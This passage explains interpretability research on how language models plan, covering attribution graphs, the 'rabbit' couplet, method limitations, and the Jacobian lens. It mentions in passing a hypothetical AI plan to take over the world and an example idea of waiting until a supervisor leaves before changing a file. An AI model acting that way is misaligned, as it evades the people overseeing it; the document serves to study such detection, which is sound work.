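To intervene, the researchers choose new activations, z′, for one or more features and add D(z′ − z) to the output of the original MLP. In the example, switching off the "it" feature changes its activation from 3 to 0, which adds −3 × (1, 2) = (−3, −6). The later layers then process the altered vector with their original neurons, not with the transcoder. If the final word changes as the graph suggests, the direction the researchers labelled has a causal role in the real model.

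Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes a word. When researchers suppress A, B almost has to weaken, because they measure B with the same encoder and the same fixed attention patterns that produced the edge from A to B. They learn more from whether C and the word also respond. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's output the most important check. They also settle their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they can't adjust them to fit the results.

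For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts and switched off each feature in turn. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. A graph is thus a fairly good guide to which interventions will matter, though it can be wrong about any particular one.

The interventions are often unnaturally strong. Setting a feature to zero may barely change the output, so the researchers often push it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they add a feature that was absent, they may make it much more active than usual. They also tend to try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that interventions need to be this strong because their features capture only part of each mechanism. As a result, an intervention is better evidence of what a feature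 does than of how much the model normally depends on it.

### The "rabbit" couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found that several of the important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without a planned last word. Features for the rhyme and features for the subject would then together raise the probability of "rabbit" only at the end of the line.

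The path starts at the end of the first line, where features active on "it" excite features for rhymes with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These excite features for words that could end the next line, including both "rabbit" and "habit". Other features promote words containing "ab", the sound in "grab". The features for candidate words at the line break then feed features at the end of the second line that raise the score of "rabbit" as the next token.

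The "rabbit" feature is not specific to planning. Hanna and Ameisen note that planning features, in both Claude and Qwen-3, seem to represent a word wherever it comes up. Lindsey and colleagues found that a "green" feature from another poem was active on that word in many kinds of text, even when the word was misspelled. The evidence for planning comes from where such a feature is active and what it causes. Activity on the word "rabbit" would not suggest planning, but here the feature is active seven words before it.

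The researchers first intervened on the features at the line break. They suppressed the features for the planned words or the rhyme, or injected different ones, and measured the probability of each possible final word. The probabilities shifted strongly in the direction expected from the graph.

The researchers then tested whether the position mattered by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding the "green" feature at each token in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the final word. If the "green" feature simply made "green" more likely to come next, it should work best at the end of the line. Its effect must instead depend on later positions using what the model stored at the line break.

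A third set of experiments examined the words in between. The researchers computed a new graph for "like", the fourth word of the line, and found the same "rabbit" features in it. These excited other features that are normally active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced this transition with one that led to "habit". They also had the model rewrite the whole line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment, and its structure changed to suit the new ending.

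The couplet therefore shows both forward and backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define them, whereas their Qwen-3 models showed little of the latter.

To see whether the result held beyond one poem, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It followed a line about falling raindrops with "And all the world is wet and green," and a line about boxes of books with "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit."

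These lines show how much control the feature has, since the model steered the sentence towards the injected word and broke the rhyme to reach it. They are weaker evidence of how well the model plans without intervention. One poem about a bot ended with "who tried to be helpful and green", which makes little sense. Another published success, for "rabbit", ends in "hare", so either the researchers counted close synonyms or they listed that example by mistake.

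The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no features. The researchers can't tell which from their graphs. They also present the couplet as a success story, chosen from a larger set of prompts, only about a quarter of which gave them satisfying insight.

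Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 but has not published its weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on the same model. They can apply the method to open models.

### Replications and tools for open models

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a software library for producing attribution graphs, together with examples from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, lets people create and share graphs without writing code.

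The library computes a graph from a single prompt, whereas earlier tools needed a dataset and a custom measure of the model's behaviour. A user can then prune the graph, label and group its nodes, and run interventions, each of which sets a new activation for a chosen feature at a given layer and token position. Hanna and colleagues report that the library works for models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. It saves memory by loading the transcoders' decoders from disk only when they are needed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate open-source implementation at about the same time.

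The library doesn't train transcoders, which is the step that takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more training text, they estimate 3,844 hours. Tracing is fast once the transcoders exist. Hanna and Ameisen needed only a minute or two per graph for Qwen-3 14B.

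In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a problem where researchers already knew part of the answer. GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer model from OpenAI, can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Work from 2023 had identified neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 were active on each token. The replacement model built with it predicted 59% of tokens correctly, which Goodfire considers consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues.

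Goodfire traced the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the most influence on the most likely answers, and then measured what they promoted for each possible starting year. Many of these features were relevant. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" tends to be active just before larger years in a list of dates, even when the date is in Roman numerals.

But unlike the known neurons, which compare the two years, this feature favoured large numbers whatever the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and it promoted years between about 10 and 30. Researchers who saw only the graph for 1711 might have mistaken either one for a general "greater than" feature.

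Goodfire concludes that the method can find meaningful structure with little guidance, but may divide a computation differently from how the network does. The test supports circuit tracing as a procedure, but it is not evidence for or against the "rabbit" result, because GPT-2 wrote no poetry.

Neuronpedia has announced support for circuit-tracer with newer transcoders trained at Meta, and for a tool from the research group OpenMOSS whose graphs also cover attention, which the original method holds fixed.

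## Why do feature graphs leave so much unexplained?

Circuit tracing fails more often than it succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and that they found planned words in about half of the poems. These rates measure how often the researchers learned something, not how much of the model's computation they explained. Ameisen and colleagues describe even their successful circuits as partial, because the graphs contain error nodes and the simplified diagrams omit many of the features in the full graphs.

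Most of the gaps come from the simplifications that make tracing possible: approximating the MLPs, holding attention fixed, displaying only active features, and studying one prompt at a time.

### Error nodes

Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They can raise or lower the activity of later features, and the graph gives each effect a weight. But no edges lead into an error node, so a researcher tracing a path backwards has to stop there.

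The reconstruction errors are large. Ameisen and colleagues' biggest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, roughly the share of the MLPs' output that the features missed. For their 18-layer research model, the best figures were 88 active features and an error of 11.5%.

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph the errors take up. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, weighted toward the nodes that most affect the output. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 for replacement.

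The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors enter at every step. If a fifth of the input to each node comes from errors, a two-step path retains 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its influence, and a four-step path retains 41%. Per-layer transcoders, which tend to give longer paths, scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement on the same prompt. A plan that takes many steps to form is therefore especially hard to trace to its origin.

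Pruning the graph so that people can read it leaves still more unexplained. For the acronym prompt, pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

In one case, researchers asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and random capitals, to write an Office macro that steals passwords. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike most text, which probably made it hard for the transcoder to imitate the model.

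Training a transcoder with more features reduces the error and improves both scores, but the gains diminish as the number of features grows, and the features become narrower.

### No plan, or a blind tool

The poems without planning features may be cases of improvisation or of plans that the transcoder missed. Suppose the model planned in a share *p* of the poems, and the transcoder revealed the plan in a share *d* of those. If there were no false alarms, Lindsey and colleagues' result for poems means that

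*p* × *d* ≈ 0.5

If the tool detects plans in half of the poems, the model could have planned only those poems, or it could have planned all of them and the tool missed the rest.

A transcoder can miss a plan in several ways. It may have no feature for the planned word, so the word's direction ends up in an error node. It may spread the word over several narrow features, each too weak to survive pruning. The plan may also be something other than a single word, such as an image or a type of ending, which a researcher looking for a word would overlook.

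Experiments that don't use features can narrow the possibilities. *Where's the Plan?*, for example, replaces whole vectors at the line break. If this changed the ending of a poem for which the transcoder showed no planning features, the line break must have held information that the transcoder didn't capture. If the ending stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on a plan at that position, though it could have stored one elsewhere.

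### Attention taken as given

In the "rabbit" graph, attention carries information about the sound of "it" to the line break. The graph shows how much information arrives and what it does there, but not why the model attended to "it" instead of "carrot", because the attention pattern is held fixed.

A feature graph that treats attention as fixed can leave out the most important step of a plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's couplets, features that represent the approaching end of a line made the Qwen-3 models attend to the earlier rhyming word. Such a graph would show the word's sound being carried forward, but not the role of the end-of-line features in retrieving it.

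Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". Attention heads called induction heads do this kind of copying by attending to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that this made the model write it again, not that the heads selected "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". Older methods had already explained this step in small models, so the researchers accept that their graph could be seen as a step backward.

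Their second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph attributes Haiku's answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but this doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers looked further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They could only guess at much of the remaining mechanism.

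Explaining attention is harder because it depends on two positions at once. An attention head computes a score for how strongly the current position should draw on an earlier one:

score = xᵀMy

Here x is the vector at the current position, y is the vector at the earlier position, and M is a table of numbers that belongs to the head. If x is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and y is a sum of features with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ, the score splits into one term for every pair:

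score = sum over all i and j of aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ)

In the "Aunt Sally" case, a large term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the word before this one was Aunt". The drawback is that 235 active features at each position produce about 55,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. Several heads may also contribute to the same result, so the explanation for any single head could mislead.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of decomposition to add attention to the graphs. It revisited the "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice examples and found pairs of features that helped explain where the model attended. This fills a gap in the graphs, but the method still relies on sparse features, so whatever those features miss remains unexplained.

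### Features that stayed off

A graph shows only the features that were active on its prompt, but sometimes the output depends on a feature that stayed off because something suppressed it. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1. A second feature contributes 2.5 to its input and a third contributes −2, so the total is 0.5 and the first feature stays off. Every edge leaving it then has a weight of zero, so the graph omits both the feature and the evidence that something suppressed it.

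The "rabbit" couplet was a favourable case because features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. If the model had fully suppressed "habit", the graph would have shown "rabbit" as the only candidate, with no sign that the model had suppressed another.

Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied why Haiku invents facts. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question it should have declined, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including any feature active on either set.

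To study a plan, a researcher could compare two poems that lead to different endings. This works only if the researcher can already guess what the alternative was. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search for future work, in which researchers would switch off active features one at a time and see which inactive ones become active.

### Features that are too narrow

A graph is easiest to read when each feature matches a concept that a person would use, but training doesn't guarantee this. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a general "say during" feature should be. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the prompts. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

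Researchers call this feature splitting. It can also leave gaps in general features. If New York and Los Angeles each have their own feature, a feature for American cities may respond to every American city except those two.

A plan to write a word can be split across features in the same way. The plan to write "night" at the end of a love poem may activate different features from the plan to write it at the end of a ghost story. Suppressing one of these features may have little effect, because others still promote the word. Researchers group these features by hand, but this takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare mechanisms across prompts.

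A smaller transcoder learns more general features but reproduces less of the model's computation. One proposed way around this trade-off is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is similar to a transcoder but reconstructs the same activation it receives. In the Matryoshka version, a small set of features must reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest, which favors general concepts, while larger sets add detail. Ameisen and colleagues think this may help because it would allow both general and specific features.

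Features can also look alike but do different things. Purvi Goel and colleagues describe a case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results. When they asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, two features were active on "green". Both responded to similar texts and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

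The inactive-seeming feature differed in that it mostly led to features for colour codes in programming. When the researchers suppressed that feature and asked the model for the hexadecimal code for green, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then tested whether a reader could spot such differences in advance. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and the researchers scored the rank of the right one from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last), so that random guessing would average 0.5:

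| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult groups, so the scores don't measure how reliable labels are in general. But the usual descriptions did only slightly better than guessing, and knowing what a feature feeds helped only modestly. In planning research, then, a feature labelled "green" at a line break may have nothing to do with a line that ends in "green".

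### The right output by another route

A transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs, but it can use different steps to produce them. Suppose that in the training text, poems about carrots nearly always have a line ending in "it". A feature that responds to the subject and one that responds to the "it" sound would then be active together. If the model uses the sound to prepare for "rabbit", the transcoder could use the subject instead and still be right almost every time. The difference would show only in a poem with just one of the two, or when a researcher changed one of them.

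Ameisen and colleagues call the match between a transcoder's mechanism and the model's "mechanistic faithfulness". They warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might compute its outputs differently from the model and fail on unfamiliar text. They hope that training the transcoder on varied data and making it match every layer, not just the final output, makes this less likely.

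Cross-layer transcoders add to the risk by shortening paths. On the Copenhagen prompt, their graph also hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other, which was visible with per-layer transcoders.

To test more broadly whether the local replacement model behaves like the original, the researchers made the same change in both and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, much more in the size of the effects than in their direction. Larger transcoders were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in size, so adding features to reduce the reconstruction error doesn't solve this problem.

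This especially matters for planning, because an early feature may affect the output through many later layers. The interventions on Haiku support the claim that the "rabbit" features at the line break affect the last word, but they are weaker evidence that the model followed each intermediate step in the graph.

### One prompt at a time

The graph for the carrot couplet doesn't show whether Haiku uses the same connections in a poem about rain, and repeating the analysis for every poem would be slow.

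Transcoders let researchers look for connections that hold across prompts. To calculate the virtual weight between two features, researchers add up the vectors that the source feature contributes in the layers before the target, then multiply the result with the target's encoder row, as they do for an edge in a graph. This calculation uses only the trained parameters, not the source's activation, so the weight is the same for every prompt.

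Most of these weights are misleading. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly all of them overlap a little, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games and found many that made no sense. To filter them, they scaled each virtual weight V by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

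adjusted weight = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, averaged over a large amount of text. Suppose a carrot feature has a virtual weight of 5 to a tax-form feature and 0.5 to a rabbit feature. If the carrot and tax-form features are never active together, the adjusted weight between them is zero. If the carrot feature's average activation is 4 when the rabbit feature is active, counting moments more when the rabbit feature is stronger, the adjusted weight between those two is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

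The adjustment made many of the game feature's connections understandable, but it can remove important ones. If one feature always keeps another off, the two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is zero. This could hide a connection that stops a model from acting on a plan. Virtual weights also leave out effects that travel through attention.

The approach worked best on addition, where the researchers could limit the map to features active on two-digit sums. Their small model had 2,931 of these, and most of the connections made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". Poetry is harder to limit this way because a couplet can be about anything.

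### Taking apart the weights, or training simpler ones

Some researchers have tried to avoid substitutes altogether by taking apart the model's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They split the weights into components that add up to the original:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Training also favours components that are simple and of which only a few are needed for any given input. For example, a layer that doubles one number and triples another has the weights

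(2 0; 0 3) = (2 0; 0 0) + (0 0; 0 3)

where a semicolon separates the rows. If the second number is zero, the layer needs only the first component, and removing the other doesn't change the output.

This method addresses unfaithfulness more directly than a transcoder does, because its components have to add up to the model's actual weights. They could still divide those weights in a misleading way. In the 2025 experiments, the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including one with superposition. A successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), handled slightly larger models and was easier to tune. These tests show that the idea can work where researchers know the right answer, but they did not involve anything like planning a couplet.

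Another approach is to train a model to be easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a particular task.

One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit explains both where the head attended and what it copied, which a graph with fixed attention cannot do.

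For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the researchers found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The circuits also explain only the sparse model, not the chatbots that people already use. The researchers reported early results from linking sparse models to ordinary ones, which again raises the question of whether the two work in the same way.

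### Should researchers still aim for a full explanation?

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth solving these problems before putting interpretability to use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests and reported the results in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Simple probes trained on the raw activations did better than probes trained on SAE features, especially on kinds of request not in the training data.

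This result shows that sparse features can lose information that matters for safety. It is about detection, so it doesn't settle whether sparse features can help explain a mechanism. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* makes the broader complaint that different teams' feature maps disagreed and generally failed to outperform simpler methods.

In December 2025, the team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They were moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on the safe development of advanced AI. They measure progress on these problems with proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when these fail.

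Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once hoped for much more. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts, but had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that the company increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehave.

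The team has changed its emphasis without rejecting the earlier work. It still studies the basic science of how models think and generalise, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of SAE.

Many researchers still pursue the older aim of reverse engineering models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full-time, compared with 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. The groups overlap, since Lee Sharkey is listed in both, and the estimates predate Anthropic's announcement.

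One argument for continuing to reverse-engineer models is that nobody can predict which basic research will turn out to be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. This supports funding some open-ended research, but it doesn't show that reverse-engineering is the right kind. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that the pragmatic approach is a compromise and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric.

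Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the most optimistic case in *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, where he argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

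He believes most such mixtures arise as a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones. In his example from a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If he is right, superposition explains much less of the difficulty than many researchers thought, and they may be able to read a network without first replacing its neurons with learned features.

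Cammarata's preliminary audit covered Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and called them poles. Zvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that Cammarata estimates about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives about 70% for a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, compared with the 1.7% that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023. Zvi warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90%.

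The essay also challenges the pragmatic strategy. Cammarata argues that each neuron a researcher understands makes its neighbours easier to understand, as in a crossword, so explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that matter for safety. A concept such as "deception" may consist of many smaller mechanisms that nobody would think to look for. If understanding accumulates this way, researchers who stop at a useful probe would miss most of the benefit.

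IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper was still to come.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if the audit were accurate. Hindustan Times reports that he worries a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Labeling each neuron correctly would not reveal such a plan, because the plan would depend on how the network uses the neurons together.

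## Can a plan be read from the words a model is poised to say?

Researchers can also read an activation through the model's own vocabulary, without labelling neurons or training features. A language model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying its last vector by a table called the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

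logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and position, U is the unembedding matrix, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads off the most likely tokens.

The logit lens works well in late layers, where the vector is close to its final form. Earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction, and the top tokens then turn into fragments. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried the lens on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after identifying the planet Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth in the network. The lens listed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58.

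Researchers at Anthropic published a refinement in July 2026 called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates what the remaining layers usually do to a vector before converting the result into words.

### How the J-lens works

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry records how far one number in the final layer's vector moves when one number in an earlier layer's vector moves slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average these tables:

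J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over 1,000 passages that resemble training text, over every position t in a passage, and over every position t′ that is the same as t or later. It therefore includes effects on words that the model might write much further on. The reading is

J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

If J(ℓ) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Once the researchers have the tables, reading an activation is cheap.

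The averaging separates what a model is generally disposed to say from what it does with an activation in one text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in half of the 1,000 passages, and raises the score of "8" by 2 in only ten passages, which ask about legs. The average effects are 0.2 for "spider" and 0.02 for "8", so the J-lens lists "spider". A Jacobian from just one of those ten passages would have put "8" first, and the researcher would have seen the answer without the step that led to it.

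The tuned lens, an earlier method, has this weakness. It uses a map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens does, but on the Mars question it gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

### Swapping two words

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token. To test whether the model uses such a direction, the researchers exchange one concept for another. They work out how much of the activation consists of the first word's vector, s, and how much consists of the second word's vector, r. If these amounts are a and b, then

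new h = h + (b − a)s + (a − b)r

For example, take s = (1, 0, 0), r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an activation of (3.6, 0.8, 5). The first two numbers match those of 3s + r, so a is 3 and b is 1. Swapping a and b gives s + 3r, and the activation becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because neither vector involves it. In a real model, the unchanged part has thousands of dimensions.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set *k* no higher than 25, about the number of J-lens vectors that were active beyond chance in a typical activation from the middle layers. The point in the J-space closest to an activation is its J-space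 component, and subtracting that component from the activation leaves the remainder.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Before the model had written any of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

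This example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. The represented word determined the ending and changed an earlier word to suit it. But the word that changed comes directly before the rhyme, and "Prepared to face the" would suit either ending. The researchers also made the swap at every token position, whereas in the "rabbit" couplet researchers changed one position at a time and found that only the line break mattered. The soldier couplet shows that a planned word can be read several words before it appears, but it doesn't show that the model depended on the word's representation at the start of the line.

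Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on a set of poetry prompts. They read each lens at the line break and looked for a known rhyme word. The J-lens recovered the word much more often than the logit lens did, and the tuned lens almost never recovered it.

### Following a sum through the layers

Arithmetic is a better test of whether the lens can follow several steps, because the correct intermediate values are known. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49, and tracked each value's rank in the J-lens list at the last token. As a check, they changed each value by a method that doesn't use the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts in which the intermediate had one value, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the two averages at a single layer.

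| Value | Reaches the top of the J-lens list | Changing it alters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 17 = 21 | Around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 21 × 2 = 42 | About eight layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 42 + 7 = 49 | In the final layers | In the last few layers |

The two methods agree closely, so the order in the list reflects the order in which the model used the values.

Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 showed more about how the steps combine. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model favoured 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers, so the model was calculating with it rather than repeating something the swap had made more likely. The lens also listed "doubled", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

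The lens showed a sequence of results, but not how the model reached 21. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, and 21 seemed to appear in the J-space already computed. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space. When they drew an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as nodes, most of the influence on the output also passed through the unnamed remainder.

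### How much reasoning passes through the J-space?

The researchers tested swaps on 50 questions that need one unspoken step. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's normal output is 8, but replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across the 50 questions, the answer changed to match the swap in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

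The "spider" vector might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

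Successful swaps still don't show that the J-space is special, because the model may also represent "spider" in directions that the lens ignores. To find out, the researchers built a second representation of each concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that hint at the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all concepts. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance of this representation. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

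| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The words' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space component of the second representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, they held the concept's J-space amounts at their values from an unaltered run. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that later layers had been converting the remainder back into J-space content, and that the model mostly drew its answer from that content. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters for questions like these, even though it accounts for a small share of the variance.

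Swaps were less reliable when the researchers tried the same concepts in many tasks, using countries, months, animals and number words with four kinds of question each. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for number words. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Swaps tended to fail where the J-lens vector for the original concept was weak before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

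In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at writing sonnets, summarising and translating. It still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

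On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to hold a step internally once it has written it down. If so, the J-lens is most useful when the chain of thought is short or absent.

### What the list leaves out

The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Many of the features outside the J-space track syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, so the size of the rest doesn't imply that it contains hidden plans. The model still needs much of that information to write at all.

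The lens can show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. A longer idea, such as waiting until a supervisor has left before changing a file, has no token. To extend the vocabulary, the researchers had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then used the average activation just before each word to derive its vector. This "template lens" could show "blackmail" in full. When the researchers used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model changed its answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer without the steps before it, and someone has to choose its words in advance.

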